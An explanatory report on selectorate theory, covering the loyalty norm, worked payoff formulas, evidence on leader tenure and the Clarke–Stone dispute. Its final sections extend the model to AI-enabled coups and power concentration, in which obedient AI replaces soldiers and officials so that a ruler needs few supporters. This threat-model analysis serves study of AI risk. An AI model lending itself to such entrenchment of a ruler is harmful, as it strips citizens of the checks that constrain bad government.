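# Selectorate theory and leaders who perform badly: AI-empowered rulers and the heads of AI companies

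## How a small group of supporters protects a leader who governs badly

Selectorate theory is a political science theory of how leaders keep power and how they spend public money to keep it. It assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office, so how well they govern depends largely on how many people they have to keep satisfied. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed the theory in several articles around 2000 and set it out in full in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They wanted to know why leaders who bring peace and prosperity lose office while others hold on through corruption, war and misery.

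According to selectorate theory, a leader who depends on few people can buy their loyalty cheaply, and the misery of everyone else has little effect on the price. The argument is mainly about governments, but Bueno de Mesquita said at the Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022), a Harvard seminar series, that he and his colleagues had studied corporations in the same terms. It also bears on newer worries that AI could free autocrats from needing supporters and that the heads of AI companies answer to too few people.

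### The people a leader needs

The *selectorate* (S) is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and could become a supporter the leader needs. The *winning coalition* (W) is the smallest set of selectorate members whose support keeps the leader in office. S and W also stand for the sizes of these groups.

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives examples of selectorates and winning coalitions. In a democracy the selectorate is the electorate. Bill Clinton's winning coalition in 1992 was the 43 percent who voted for him or, on a stricter count, the just over 38 percent he needed to beat George Bush, who took 38. A military junta has a small selectorate, roughly the officers senior enough to install or remove a leader, and a smaller coalition within it. Saddam Hussein's Iraq held rigged elections in which every adult could vote,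 so its selectorate was huge, but Hussein depended only on the Republican Guard and a clan of close relatives. The junta and Iraq both have a small winning coalition (W), but they differ enormously in W/S, the coalition as a share of the selectorate, and much of the theory depends on that ratio. *Power Tool or Dull Blade*, a critical article on the theory, expresses doubt that either the selectorate or the winning coalition is a very useful concept in autocracies without working formal rules for changing leaders.

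A leader can reward supporters with two kinds of benefit. Public goods, such as safety or the rule of law, reach everyone in the society. Private goods, such as contracts or bribes, go to supporters, and the leader can withhold them from others. Most policies provide both. An army protects the whole country and also enriches the firms that supply it, and those firms gain more when the leader gives the contracts to cronies than when he opens them to bidding.

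The size of the coalition determines whether a leader does better by spending on public goods or on private payments to her supporters. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, imagine a leader with $1,000. If she spends it all on a public good, everyone in the society gets something worth $20. If she pays it out privately, 10 supporters would get $100 each and prefer the money, while 100 supporters would get only $10 each and prefer the public good. The two options are equal at 50 supporters, who get $20 each either way. In a country of a million people, the public good would be worth $20 million in total, but a leader with ten supporters will still pay them the $1,000 instead.

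Selectorate theorists' favourite illustration is Leopold II, who ruled two countries at once. As king of Belgium he worked with an elected government, and he backed public works and laws to protect women and children. In the Congo Free State, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, he needed only the support of the Force Publique, an armed force of fewer than 20,000 men. There he ran a slave labour system for ivory and rubber in which as many as 10 million people may have died. Belgium and the Congo differed in far more than coalition size, so the case illustrates the mechanism but is a weak test of it.

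This implies two claims about survival that are easily confused. The *tenure claim* is that leaders with small winning coalitions stay in office longer. The *insulation claim* is that poor results for the public raise a leader's risk of removal less when the winning coalition is small. Either could be true without the other. A junta might replace its leader every two years for reasons unrelated to the state of the country, which would be short tenure with strong insulation. An autocrat might last for decades and still fall within months of a famine. In the 2001 essay, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make both claims. They write that large-coalition leaders lose office more often and that, in autocracies, loyalty "insulates leaders from being turned out of office" over bad public policy.

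Neither claim means that a leader can stop paying supporters. The same essay warns that small-coalition leaders who put good policy ahead of their backers are likely to lose those backers to a challenger. Randall Holcombe, who reviewed the 2003 book for the Independent Institute, adds that a financial crisis can become a political one when a leader can no longer afford the essential backers. This is why the book criticises the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund for bailing out failing governments. Policy bad enough to empty the treasury does eventually affect the supporters, because the leader can no longer pay them.

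### One round of the game

The 2002 article models this as an endlessly repeated game. In every round the state has the same resources, R, and a leader and a challenger compete to control them.

1. The leader names her coalition and announces how much she will spend on public goods and how much she will pay each member privately. She keeps whatever is left.
2. The challenger sees her offer, names a coalition of his own and makes a counter-offer.
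3. Each member of the selectorate picks one of the two. The leader falls only if fewer than W members of her coalition stay with her and at least W members of his coalition choose him.
4. The winner carries out the promised spending. If the challenger has won, he now learns who in the selectorate really likes him, and from the next round on he governs with the W people who like him most.

The liking in step 4 is *affinity*, selectorate theory's term for a selectorate member's personal or ideological attachment to a particular leader, apart from any payment. Leaders prefer supporters with high affinity because rivals find them harder to lure away. But nobody knows their own affinity for the challenger until he is in office, so someone who helps him to power has only a W/S chance of a place in his later coalition. That chance is one in a hundred with 10 places and a selectorate of 1,000, and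 one in two in a junta where 10 of 20 generals rule.

The challenger can offer a great deal today. He can invite people to "rob the palace blind", as Bueno de Mesquita put it at the Growth Lab, but he cannot commit to keeping them on afterwards. The leader has already chosen whom to keep in her coalition, so her supporters can count on being paid in future years. She can therefore keep them while paying less than he offers. This reluctance to defect is called the *loyalty norm*. It comes from self-interest, not gratitude or honour, and is stronger when W/S is small.

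The loyalty norm also gives an autocrat a reason to hold elections that nobody else can win. Nearly any Soviet citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence, so the ruling elite had many possible replacements for a disloyal colleague. A leader free to design the system would choose a small coalition and a large selectorate, but her supporters would prefer a small selectorate because it makes them harder to replace and forces her to reward them more.

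### What loyalty costs

The leader wants to spend as little as she can get away with. When affinities are negligible, the amount is the m that satisfies this condition:

v(m,W) = (1 − δ) v(R,W) + δ[p v(m,W) + (1 − p) u(m,W)], where p = W/S

- m is what the leader spends on goods in each round, and R is everything available in that round.
- W and S are the sizes of the winning coalition and the selectorate, so p is a defector's chance of a place in the challenger's later coalition.
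- δ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience: a benefit in the next round counts for δ times the same benefit now.
- v(m,W) is what one coalition member gains when a leader spends m on the best mix of public and private goods for a coalition of size W. v(R,W) is the same thing when the leader spends everything.
- u(m,W) is what the public goods in that mix are worth on their own, which is all that anyone outside the coalition receives.

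The formula comes from the choice facing a supporter whom the challenger is courting. If she stays, she gets v(m,W) in every round. If she defects, she gets v(R,W) once, because the challenger will spend everything to win. After that he behaves as the old leader did, so she gets v(m,W) with probability W/S and only u(m,W) with probability 1 − W/S. Setting the two payoff streams equal and multiplying by 1 − δ gives the condition. A leader who spends slightly less than m loses that supporter and therefore loses office.

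Two limiting cases, simplified for this report rather than taken from the original paper, give a rough sense of the sizes involved. In the first, the leader can offer only private goods, and a supporter values each dollar equally. Then v(m,W) is m/W, u is zero, and the condition becomes m = R(1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S). In the second, she can offer only public goods. A defector still enjoys these whoever is in power, so v and u are equal, every term containing W/S cancels, and m = R. The results below use R = $1,000 and δ = 0.9.

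| Supporters needed (W) | Selectorate (S) | Goods on offer | Leader spends | Leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | Private only | $101 | $899 |
| 10 | 20 | Private only | $182 | $818 |
| 500 | 1,000 | Private only | $182 | $818 |
| Any number up to half of S | Any | Public only | $1,000 | $0 |

The ten supporters in the top row each turn down an immediate $100 for about $10 a round, which illustrates the loyalty norm. According to the book, "Leaders in such systems need not spend much to survive." *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2006) quotes this line before disputing the statistical evidence.

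In the private-goods rows, making the coalition fifty times larger adds only $81 to the bill. The switch to public goods does far more to weaken a leader's protection, since a supporter who lives mainly off public goods has little to lose by defecting. In the paper's $1,000 example, the switch comes at 50 supporters. A leader who needs 49 pays them privately and spends about $105, while one who needs 51 has to provide the public good, which takes the full $1,000. The jump is abrupt because the arithmetic is simplified. In the 2002 model, both goods have diminishing returns, so leaders always provide some of each and the change is gradual.

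These figures also show why a leader with few supporters can survive governing badly. Suppose the leader with ten supporters is so inept that only $200 of every $1,000 reaches anybody, while a challenger could deliver the whole sum. She can still cover the $101. But if the leader who can offer only public goods wastes a single dollar, the challenger's offer is better than hers.

If the theory is correct, patience makes the supporters worse off. If their patience, δ, falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the leader with ten supporters has to spend $503 instead of $101, because supporters who care less about the future are less afraid of losing their place in the group.

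### How leaders fall

No leader in this game ever loses office in equilibrium, because she can always match the challenger's best offer and does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say this in the 2002 article, and they offer the link to tenure as a conjecture added to the model. The conjecture relies on the *reserve*, the resources a leader keeps after paying what is needed to hold the coalition. When a crisis comes, a leader with a reserve can compensate her supporters until it passes. If revenue collapsed for a year, the leader who had been keeping $899 a round could go on paying her ten people out of savings, while a leader who had been spending everything on public goods would have no savings to use.

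The conjecture is plausible, but it also requires that she saved the money. In the model she can use the reserve as she likes, and if she has spent it on palaces, she cannot easily use it to pay generals.

*Building Blocks of Politics*, a long summary of the 2003 book that Bueno de Mesquita read before publication, describes the same rule for removing a leader but more ways for her to lose power under it. For example, leaders and challengers differ in competence, meaning how much they can deliver from the same revenue. A leader who does not know how competent her challenger is has to guess how much to spend, and she can lose if she guesses too low. Competence helps a leader survive in every system, but it matters much more where the coalition is large, which is another form of the insulation claim.

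A leader can also lose this protection by falling ill. Supporters of a dying leader know that their payments will soon stop, so they start looking for a successor. Leaders with small coalitions therefore hide their illnesses or line up an heir who can credibly promise to keep the same supporters.

A leader's early years are also dangerous. In the simple game, a new leader learns everyone's affinity at once. In reality this takes years, according to the 2002 article, and until she has finished, her supporters fear that she will drop them. Staying with her is therefore risky, as defecting is, which weakens their loyalty. As she sorts her coalition, those who remain become surer of their places and the loyalty norm strengthens. This matters most where private goods make up most of the reward, so an autocrat's risk of removal starts high and then falls, while a democrat's stays high. Autocrats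 who survive the first few years often stay in power until old age or illness removes them.

*Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) has since added this gradual learning to the model, along with shocks that can bring a leader down. Affinity in this model is the leader's liking for the supporter, though the paper notes that it could also be the supporter's liking for the leader. In each round, the leader has some chance of spotting a supporter she distrusts, and she replaces anyone she spots. Suppose that half of her first coalition are people she will come to distrust, and that she has a 30 percent chance of spotting each of them in any round (illustrative values, not the paper's). A supporter then has a 15 percent risk of losing his place in the first round. If he is still there in the sixth round, his risk is about 4 percent, and if he lasts to the eleventh,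 it is below 1 percent.

A place in the coalition becomes more valuable as it becomes more secure. The leader can then pay her supporters less and still become harder to remove, because they have more to lose from a change of leader. They are also more willing to put down a revolt, so she has less reason to give the public benefits to prevent one. In this version of the theory, leaders govern worse the longer they stay in power, including in democracies.

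### When removal takes a supermajority

Everything so far assumes that W is no more than about half of S. When W is greater than (S + 1)/2, the effect of coalition size reverses, because in step 3 of the game a challenger wins only if he assembles W supporters of his own. If he needs 900 people out of 1,000, the leader can stay in power by keeping 101, which leaves him one short. If he needs 991, she has to keep only ten.

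In general, the leader needs S − W + 1 supporters to stay in power, a number that shrinks as W grows. The term "winning coalition" becomes ambiguous here, since W now counts the people a challenger must gather, and the leader survives with far fewer. Like an autocrat, she relies more on private goods and spends less overall, and she may be even safer than one. In the $1,000 example, the autocrat with ten supporters spends $101 a round. A leader protected by the 991 rule spends only about $20, because her challenger has to spread his offer over nearly everybody.

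Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suspect that such systems are rare because members of the selectorate who have some influence over their leader would resist a rule that weakens it. The result also depends on the challenger having to assemble W people before the leader loses power. The researchers find that this kind of blocking no longer works if a leader falls as soon as she has lost too many of her own supporters, whether or not anyone is ready to replace her.

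## What the evidence shows about small coalitions and survival

Testing the theory requires a value of W for every country in every year, and nobody has a list of the people each ruler could not do without. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore estimate coalition size from Polity, a dataset that describes the political institutions of almost every state since 1800. A country earns one point for each of these features:

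- Its government is neither military nor a mixture of military and civilian rule.
- Its chief executive did not inherit the job or win it in a rigged, unopposed election.
- The route to the top job is more open than heredity.
- Stable political groups regularly compete for national influence.

W is the total divided by four, so it can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. S is based on a single item. A country scores 0 if it has no legislature, 0.5 if heredity or the ruler decides who sits in it, and 1 if the people elect it.

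These scores are based on institutions rather than a count of people. *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters* (Quiroz Flores and Smith, 2013) gives the democracies of Western Europe a 1, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait generally a 0.25, and Pakistan a 0 after Pervez Musharraf's 1999 coup. Some other scores are harder to believe. Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore and the Soviet Union of 1990 both get 0.75, the same as India. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call their measures "crude and primitive" but think they are good enough to show central tendencies.

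A bigger difficulty is that the measures overlap. Clarke and Stone report a correlation of 0.99 between the measures of W and W/S, so nobody can use these data to separate the effect of a small coalition from the effect of a strong loyalty norm. W also has a correlation of about 0.8 with standard measures of democracy, so almost any finding about small coalitions could be a finding about dictatorship in general.

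### How long leaders last

Simple averages support the tenure claim. Holcombe's review for the Independent Institute gives the usual summary of the 2003 book, that autocrats stay in office roughly twice as long as democratic leaders. The gap is somewhat smaller in the data on about 3,000 leaders that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compiled in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (2018).

| Coalition score (W) | Mean years in office | Median years in office |
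|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.24 | 2.36 |
| 0.25 | 4.51 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 4.56 | 2.18 |
| 0.75 | 3.63 | 2.26 |
| 1 | 3.09 | 1.56 |

Median tenure shows no steady trend. Half of the leaders who score 0.25 are gone within 16 months, sooner than leaders in full democracies. A minority of very long reigns raises the autocratic averages. In the 2001 essay, a quarter of autocrats stayed for more than eight years, and almost no democrats did. Only autocrats lasted 40 years, and only about 2 percent of them did so.

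Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that leaders with small coalitions are the most likely to lose office in their first year and the most likely to still be in office after ten. Selectorate theory predicts this pattern, because a new leader's supporters do not yet know whether she will keep them. Their statistical model covers 1,473 leaders and 1,220 removals by domestic opponents or voters. Its estimates imply that a leader with the lowest coalition score faces about a third as much risk of removal in the tenth year as in the first, while the risk for a leader with the highest score hardly changes. Term limits do not explain the difference, since the results are similar without term-limited leaders. The first-year pattern is different in the 2001 essay, where nearly half of democratic leaders left office within about a year, compared with only a third of autocrats.

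Among leaders with the lowest coalition score, 46 percent lost power irregularly, for example in a coup or a revolution, compared with under 1 percent in the highest category. A small-coalition leader's risk of losing office by regular means drops steeply with time, but the risk of a coup or revolution stays roughly constant. Loyalty does not easily explain these patterns, because coups are often carried out by people the leader was supposed to be keeping happy. The way coalition size is measured may also partly account for the high rate of irregular removal. Military governments lose a point on the score, which pushes governments that soldiers installed, and may well remove, toward the lowest category.

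The same paper includes a more direct test of the loyalty norm, based on the prediction that supporters desert a dying leader. Leaders do not choose when to fall ill, so illness is closer to a natural experiment than most evidence in this literature. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used obituaries to find out what leaders had died of, then looked back at how they had fared in office. In the year they were going to die of a chronic illness, leaders were nearly four times as likely as healthy ones to lose power to domestic opponents.

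Economic growth was about two percentage points higher under sick leaders, which fits the idea that dying leaders have to pay their supporters more. If illness simply made leaders govern worse, growth should have fallen. But the theory also predicts that illness does the most damage where coalitions are small, and the paper's support for it is weaker here because it finds no significant difference by coalition size.

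Some evidence also supports the conjecture that a reserve keeps leaders in power. Rulers can collect income from natural resources without much help from the population, and when that income is higher by ten percentage points of GDP, their risk of removal is about 17 percent lower. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* that leaders with oil money or foreign aid are the best equipped to survive revolutionary threats. These leaders can restrict the press and public assembly even if this damages the economy, because they don't depend on it for taxes.

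### Whether bad results cost them less

To test the insulation claim, the 2001 essay compares leaders who did exceptionally well with leaders who did exceptionally badly. It counts performance as good when a country is at peace and its income growth is in the top quarter of all countries, and as bad when its black-market premium is in the top quarter. This premium is the gap between the official exchange rate and the street price of foreign money, and insiders with access to the official rate can profit from it.

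| Coalition | Performance | Years until half have left | Years until 90 percent have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Good | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Large | Bad | 1.5 | 8 |
| Small | Good | 5 | 13.5 |
| Small | Bad | 4 | 19 |

Bad performance cuts the typical large-coalition leader's time in office by two-thirds and the typical small-coalition leader's by a fifth, as the insulation claim predicts. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also conclude from the last column that bad policy helps autocrats stay in power. That conclusion is much less secure, because the black-market premium measures favours to insiders as much as harm to the public, and autocrats who have already lasted 15 years have had more time to build up a system of favours. The comparison does not show whether the high premium or the long tenure came first.

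Natural disasters make a better test, because no leader causes an earthquake but a government can affect how many people die in one. Quiroz Flores and Smith studied 1,111 leaders who held office between 1961 and 2004. They separated the number of disasters in a year from the number of deaths, and treated deaths as a sign of how well the government had prepared and responded.

Quiroz Flores and Smith estimate that five disasters without deaths raise an autocrat's risk of removal by about 20 percent and lower a democrat's by about 7 percent. If the disasters also kill 10,000 people, the democrat's risk nearly doubles and the autocrat's barely changes. They explain the autocrat's vulnerability by protest, and write that "dead people cannot revolt." Disasters crowd angry survivors together in camps and can weaken the police and army, which makes it easier to organise against the government. After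 Cyclone Nargis struck Burma in 2008, the junta kept survivors out of the larger towns and within a week was breaking up their makeshift camps by force.

The evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. A toll of 10,000 deaths occurs in about one in 500 democratic country-years. For 100 deaths, a more ordinary disaster, the same estimates imply that a democratic leader's risk of losing office rises by about 40 percent. Deaths have a statistically significant effect in democracies and no significant effect in autocracies, but that does not establish that the two effects differ. In the main model, the estimated difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Quiroz Flores and Smith got similar results when they replaced W with Polity's democracy score, which means that the pattern does not depend on their measure of coalition size, but also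 that they cannot show coalition size is the cause.

Neither Quiroz Flores and Smith nor Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) show that a small coalition protects a leader from a bad economy. If autocrats did not have to worry about the public's welfare, a poor economy should hurt them less than it hurts democrats. In one of Quiroz Flores and Smith's models, each extra point of growth instead lowers an autocrat's risk of removal by about 4 percent and has almost no effect on a democrat's. They doubt this model because it assumes that risk changes over time in the same way in every system, and in their alternative model the difference is not significant. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's estimates, growth helps democrats slightly more, but that difference is not significant either.

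Treisman (2012), in *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason*, finds that economic growth helps autocrats survive. Causation could run the other way, since a secure ruler might attract investment, so Treisman also used growth in a country's trading partners to isolate the part of its own growth that the ruler had not produced. The result held up, including after adjustments for war, civil war and the ruler's age and time in office.

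Treisman's explanation could reconcile the growth results with the disaster results. Growth makes a ruler more popular, which intimidates rivals, and it also brings in revenue to spend on patronage or repression. A recession therefore leaves less money for the ruler's supporters, even if the ruler is indifferent to everyone else. Deaths in a remote province need not reduce revenue much. If this is right, a small coalition protects a leader from the political consequences of public suffering only as long as revenue keeps coming in. That claim is narrower than "bad policy is good politics" but closer to what the model implies.

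### Is it coalition size or democracy?

The best-known dispute about the theory is over whether W explains anything that democracy does not. The 2003 book reported that W predicted many policy outcomes even after controlling for democracy, but Clarke and Stone showed that the book had not really controlled for it.

Large coalitions, democracy and wealth tend to go together. An ordinary regression that includes all three estimates the effect of each from the variation it doesn't share with the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead used coalition size (W) and selectorate size (S) to predict each country's level of democracy and national income, then controlled only for the parts that W and S didn't predict. This attributed to W any effect it shared with democracy and wealth, so the estimate for W was the same as if those controls had been left out.

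For example, the book estimated that moving from the smallest coalition to the largest raises the national savings rate by 12.64 points. Clarke and Stone calculate that the method wrongly added 23.04 points for income and subtracted 7.82 for democracy. Without these errors, the estimate is −2.58 points, which is not statistically different from zero.

Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 coefficients from the book in this way, and 33 no longer supported it. Of these, 28 lost statistical significance and five became significant in the opposite direction. The book's original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. For example, the book associated the largest coalitions with nearly 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, which Clarke and Stone found to be more than four times too high. Some findings held up, including those on trade, childhood immunisation and girls' secondary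 education.

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of the method, dropped it, and ran new tests that controlled only for elements of democracy not already part of W. W was significant in the predicted direction for 28 of 31 public and private goods, and for 25 of them it explained more of the variation than the other elements did.

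Much of the disagreement is about what it means to control for democracy when W is itself built from parts of a democracy score. Controlling for the whole score, as Clarke and Stone did, removes some of what W is supposed to capture. The approach in the reply is reasonable and avoids that problem, but it shows only that competitive, open, civilian government goes with better public services. Many theories predict this association, and most of them do not involve winning coalitions.

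Clarke and Stone re-examined the book's two main chapters on policy but not its chapter on how long leaders survive, so their results do not refute the book's claim about survival. The results do weaken its explanation for that claim, because the policy chapters provided the main evidence that leaders with small coalitions favour private goods over public ones.

Other critics, including Ryan Kennedy in 2009, object to the indicators themselves. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade*, Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson raise a more basic doubt about autocracies without working rules. If such a country has no definite winning coalition, better data cannot measure the coalition's size. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith replied in 2018 that critics had not offered systematic improvements and that the old indicators had passed many tests. In 2022 they produced a new measure of W using data from V-Dem, a project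 that asks country experts to rate political institutions. The new measure is less crude than the old one, but it is still unclear whether it measures a winning coalition.

### Leaders and regimes

Economic growth can also help a leader stay in power while making the regime less likely to last. Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali ruled Tunisia from 1987 until he fled in 2011, and income per person rose from about $2,500 to more than $8,000 during his rule. Treisman finds that such growth helps a dictator stay in office from year to year, but that higher income makes democracy more likely over 10 to 20 years, with the change usually coming after the incumbent has gone.

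Selectorate theory is mainly about rulers, although researchers have also applied it to regimes. Gallagher and Hanson (2013) used it to examine why some communist regimes collapsed while others survived. The strongest recent challenge to the theory also comes from research on regimes. Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues reported in 2025 that regimes with larger and more diverse support last longer, a finding that V-Dem summarised in May 2026. This finding and the theory's claim that small coalitions help rulers stay in power could both be true, even though they seem opposed. Communist China had had five leaders by 2001 without a change of regime. A broad base of support might keep a ruling party in power for decades without helping its individual leaders stay in office.

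The "support coalition" in this research also differs from W because it includes all the groups that back a regime, not just the people the leader cannot do without. A ruler may have the sympathy of millions of farmers and still depend on a few dozen officers. Such a regime has a large support coalition and a tiny W, so its long survival would not contradict the theory.

Knutsen and colleagues found that a larger support coalition reduced the risk from uprisings but not from coups. This is probably because an uprising needs crowds, which the regime's supporters do not join, while a coup needs only a few people in the right positions. Farmers who support the regime can do little to stop officers from removing the ruler. The finding is evidence against any general claim that rulers are safest with small coalitions. It is much weaker evidence about how easily a ruler can buy off the few people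 able to remove him, which is what selectorate theory is meant to explain.

The political scientist José Kaire challenges the theory on that question, arguing that a few elites constrain a dictator better than many do because a small group can coordinate. In the basic selectorate model, supporters do not bargain as a group, and ten of them settle for about $10 each out of $1,000. Ten generals who trust one another could demand far more by threatening to leave together, and could promise one another places under the next leader. A thousand minor officials would find that much harder. If Kaire is right, a ruler with a very small coalition is secure only while its members cannot act together.

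## Whether AI would free rulers from needing supporters

A ruler who did not need generals would not have to worry about whether they could act together. Several writers on AI think that this could happen, and their argument has four steps:

1. Rulers need people to fight, police and administer for them.
2. AI could do this work.
3. Fewer people could then bring a ruler down by withdrawing their support.
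4. A ruler could therefore govern worse and still survive.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the case most fully in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. They note that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that people's reluctance to follow illegal orders has always limited what rulers can do. Sufficiently advanced AI could do these people's jobs while obeying one person. Strikes would then lose their force, and a new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped in the takeover. The report assumes AI and robots far more capable than those available when it was published in April 2025. It does not assume a fully automated army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

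The report's argument resembles selectorate theory but does not draw on it. Its reference list includes Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* but nothing by Bueno de Mesquita. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, do cite *The Logic of Political Survival* for the first step of their argument, that a dictator's supporters can abandon or overthrow him. The claim that loyal AI would end this dependence is their own. An earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), cites the same book for the narrower point that autocrats spend money on a small elite to prevent coups.

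In *Tearing at the Seams?*, Moritz von Knebel (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from research on the origins of democracy, without referring to selectorate theory. Elites gave ordinary people the vote partly because they needed mass armies and educated workers, and automation could remove both needs. The argument is about why elites share power, so it concerns the survival of regimes more than that of individual leaders.

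The fourth step gets the least attention. Forethought expects AI to give rulers an "unprecedentedly stable and unaccountable grip on power", but neither it nor the other works estimates how much a ruler would gain from needing fewer people. Selectorate theory can provide a rough estimate.

### What a smaller coalition would save

Automating a job does not necessarily reduce W, because most people on the state's payroll are not in the winning coalition. In a democracy the coalition consists of voters, so a robot army would leave W unchanged unless the leader used it to override elections. This is why coups are so important in Forethought's argument. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar has also described a slower route, in which elections, laws and strikes could continue but no longer have much effect, because powerful people would not need anyone's cooperation to carry out large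 projects.

Suppose W does fall. A leader who can offer only private goods spends R(1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S), according to the formula from the first section. The figures below again use R = $1,000 and δ = 0.9.

| Supporters needed (W) | Selectorate (S) | Leader spends | Each supporter gets | Leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | $110 | $1.10 | $890 |
| 10 | 1,000 | $101 | $10 | $899 |
| 1 | 1,000 | $100 | $100 | $900 |
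| 10 | 20 | $182 | $18 | $818 |

Dropping 90 of her 100 supporters saves the ruler only $9. Even a single supporter costs her $100 a round, because a challenger could offer that person the whole $1,000 at once and she has to make loyalty worth more. She is also hardly better protected from bad results, since she can waste 90 percent of the revenue and still pay ten supporters what they require, compared with 89 percent when she has 100.

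So a dictator who already depends on few people gains little from needing fewer, but a leader who depends on many gains much more. In the earlier example, needing 49 people instead of 51 lets a leader stop providing the public good and cuts her costs from $1,000 to about $105. The real change would be more gradual, but the example suggests that automation threatens good government most where the winning coalition is now large. Forethought and von Knebel also worry about democracies, though for different reasons.

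The formula probably understates how much a ruler could gain from replacing soldiers with machines. Supporters in the model care only about what they receive, so they would shoot at a crowd if they were paid enough. Real soldiers sometimes refuse. If machines did not, a ruler could carry out orders that soldiers would not now obey at any price. This would matter even to a dictator with a tiny coalition.

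### The people who run the machines

An automated army needs people to build, supply, repair and direct it. If they could disable it or turn it against the ruler, they would become her new winning coalition.

The technicians might also be harder to replace than the soldiers were. A ruler can find another infantryman almost anywhere, but perhaps only a few people understand the systems that her rule depends on. In that case S shrinks along with W, and the regime becomes something like a junta. With ten essential technicians in a pool of 20, the bill rises to $182, more than the $110 she paid before automating anything.

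She could avoid this by training a large reserve of technicians, or by buying systems that almost anyone can operate. AI might also do the technical work. Forethought expects it eventually to take over AI research itself, which would leave a few executives or officials in charge of a vast automated workforce. The technicians' bargaining power may therefore be temporary, although von Knebel notes that human talent is still a bottleneck in AI development.

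In China, AI may be enlarging the pool of possible supporters instead. In a July interview, *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) suggests that the country's AI sector could give Xi Jinping an alternative base of support. One of Xi's closest allies leads the new Central Science and Technology Commission, and the state promotes AI firms that follow Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. New elites who owe their success to Xi would give him more freedom to act against established ones. Kaire adds that we do not yet know how far this goes.

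In selectorate theory's terms, Kaire describes an increase in S. If Xi needs no more supporters than before but has more people to choose from, each existing supporter is easier to replace. This is a move from the bottom row of the table to the second row, which cuts the bill from $182 to $101. But established elites could resist. Kaire's research on economic liberalisation found that dictators with strong elites often reassure them by repressing outsiders who threaten their influence, and Xi could repress newly rich AI entrepreneurs for the same reason.

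### The danger of being replaced

The basic model assumes that loyal supporters are certain to keep their places. Tamar Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, considers what happens when they are less certain. At the extreme, supporters are as unsure of their future under the incumbent as under a challenger, so the incumbent has no advantage and must match the challenger's whole offer.

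In Zeilberger's example, the coalition has 300 members and the selectorate has 10,000. When only the challenger's future coalition is uncertain, the leader keeps about 20,780 units of revenue for herself. When both coalitions are equally uncertain, she keeps nothing, public goods rise from 352 to 602 units, and each supporter's private reward rises from 43 to 52.

Zeilberger has purges in mind, but a general who expects a machine to take his job has a similar reason to doubt his future. Suppose automation has a 20 percent chance of making any given supporter unnecessary in each round, whoever is in power. The supporter then values future rewards less, as if he were less patient and δ had fallen from 0.9 to 0.72. The ruler with ten supporters and a selectorate of 1,000 now has to spend $282 instead of $101.

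AI also makes defection less attractive, since a challenger who took power could automate too and would need fewer people. But this can't lower the ruler's bill below $100, while insecurity among her own supporters can raise it towards $1,000. If this reasoning is right, a ruler is in most danger when she still needs her supporters but they can see that she plans to replace them. She could reduce the danger by hiding the plan or by automating too quickly for them to act.

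### Revenue that does not depend on citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their roles, extends the argument to state revenue. States have historically needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service, which gave governments a reason to respond to citizens. A state with another source of wealth can use it to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. Von Knebel compares this situation to that of the Gulf states, which grew rich from oil and remained authoritarian, and notes that researchers disagree about whether data and computing power will work like oil.

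More revenue does not by itself make loyalty cheaper relative to the state's income. If revenue R rises tenfold, the challenger can offer ten times as much, so the ruler still has to spend about a tenth of R to keep her supporters. But she also keeps ten times as much, and a larger reserve helps her through a crisis. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that income from natural resources already seems to have this effect.

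More importantly, AI would change what makes revenue fall. If Treisman is right about why recessions hurt autocrats, the public now has some indirect protection, because a ruler who ruins the economy eventually cannot pay her supporters. If data centres and robots produced most of the country's income, bad schools, epidemics and emigration would reduce government revenue much less. AI would then strengthen the insulation claim where the existing evidence for it is weakest. This is an extreme forecast. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes the radical concentration of the global economy by human-level AI as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very serious outcome.

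Revenue from AI would also create new dependencies. A ruler whose country cannot make advanced chips has to keep foreign suppliers willing to sell them. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries. This would give those countries some leverage over an autocrat who needed their chips or computing power.

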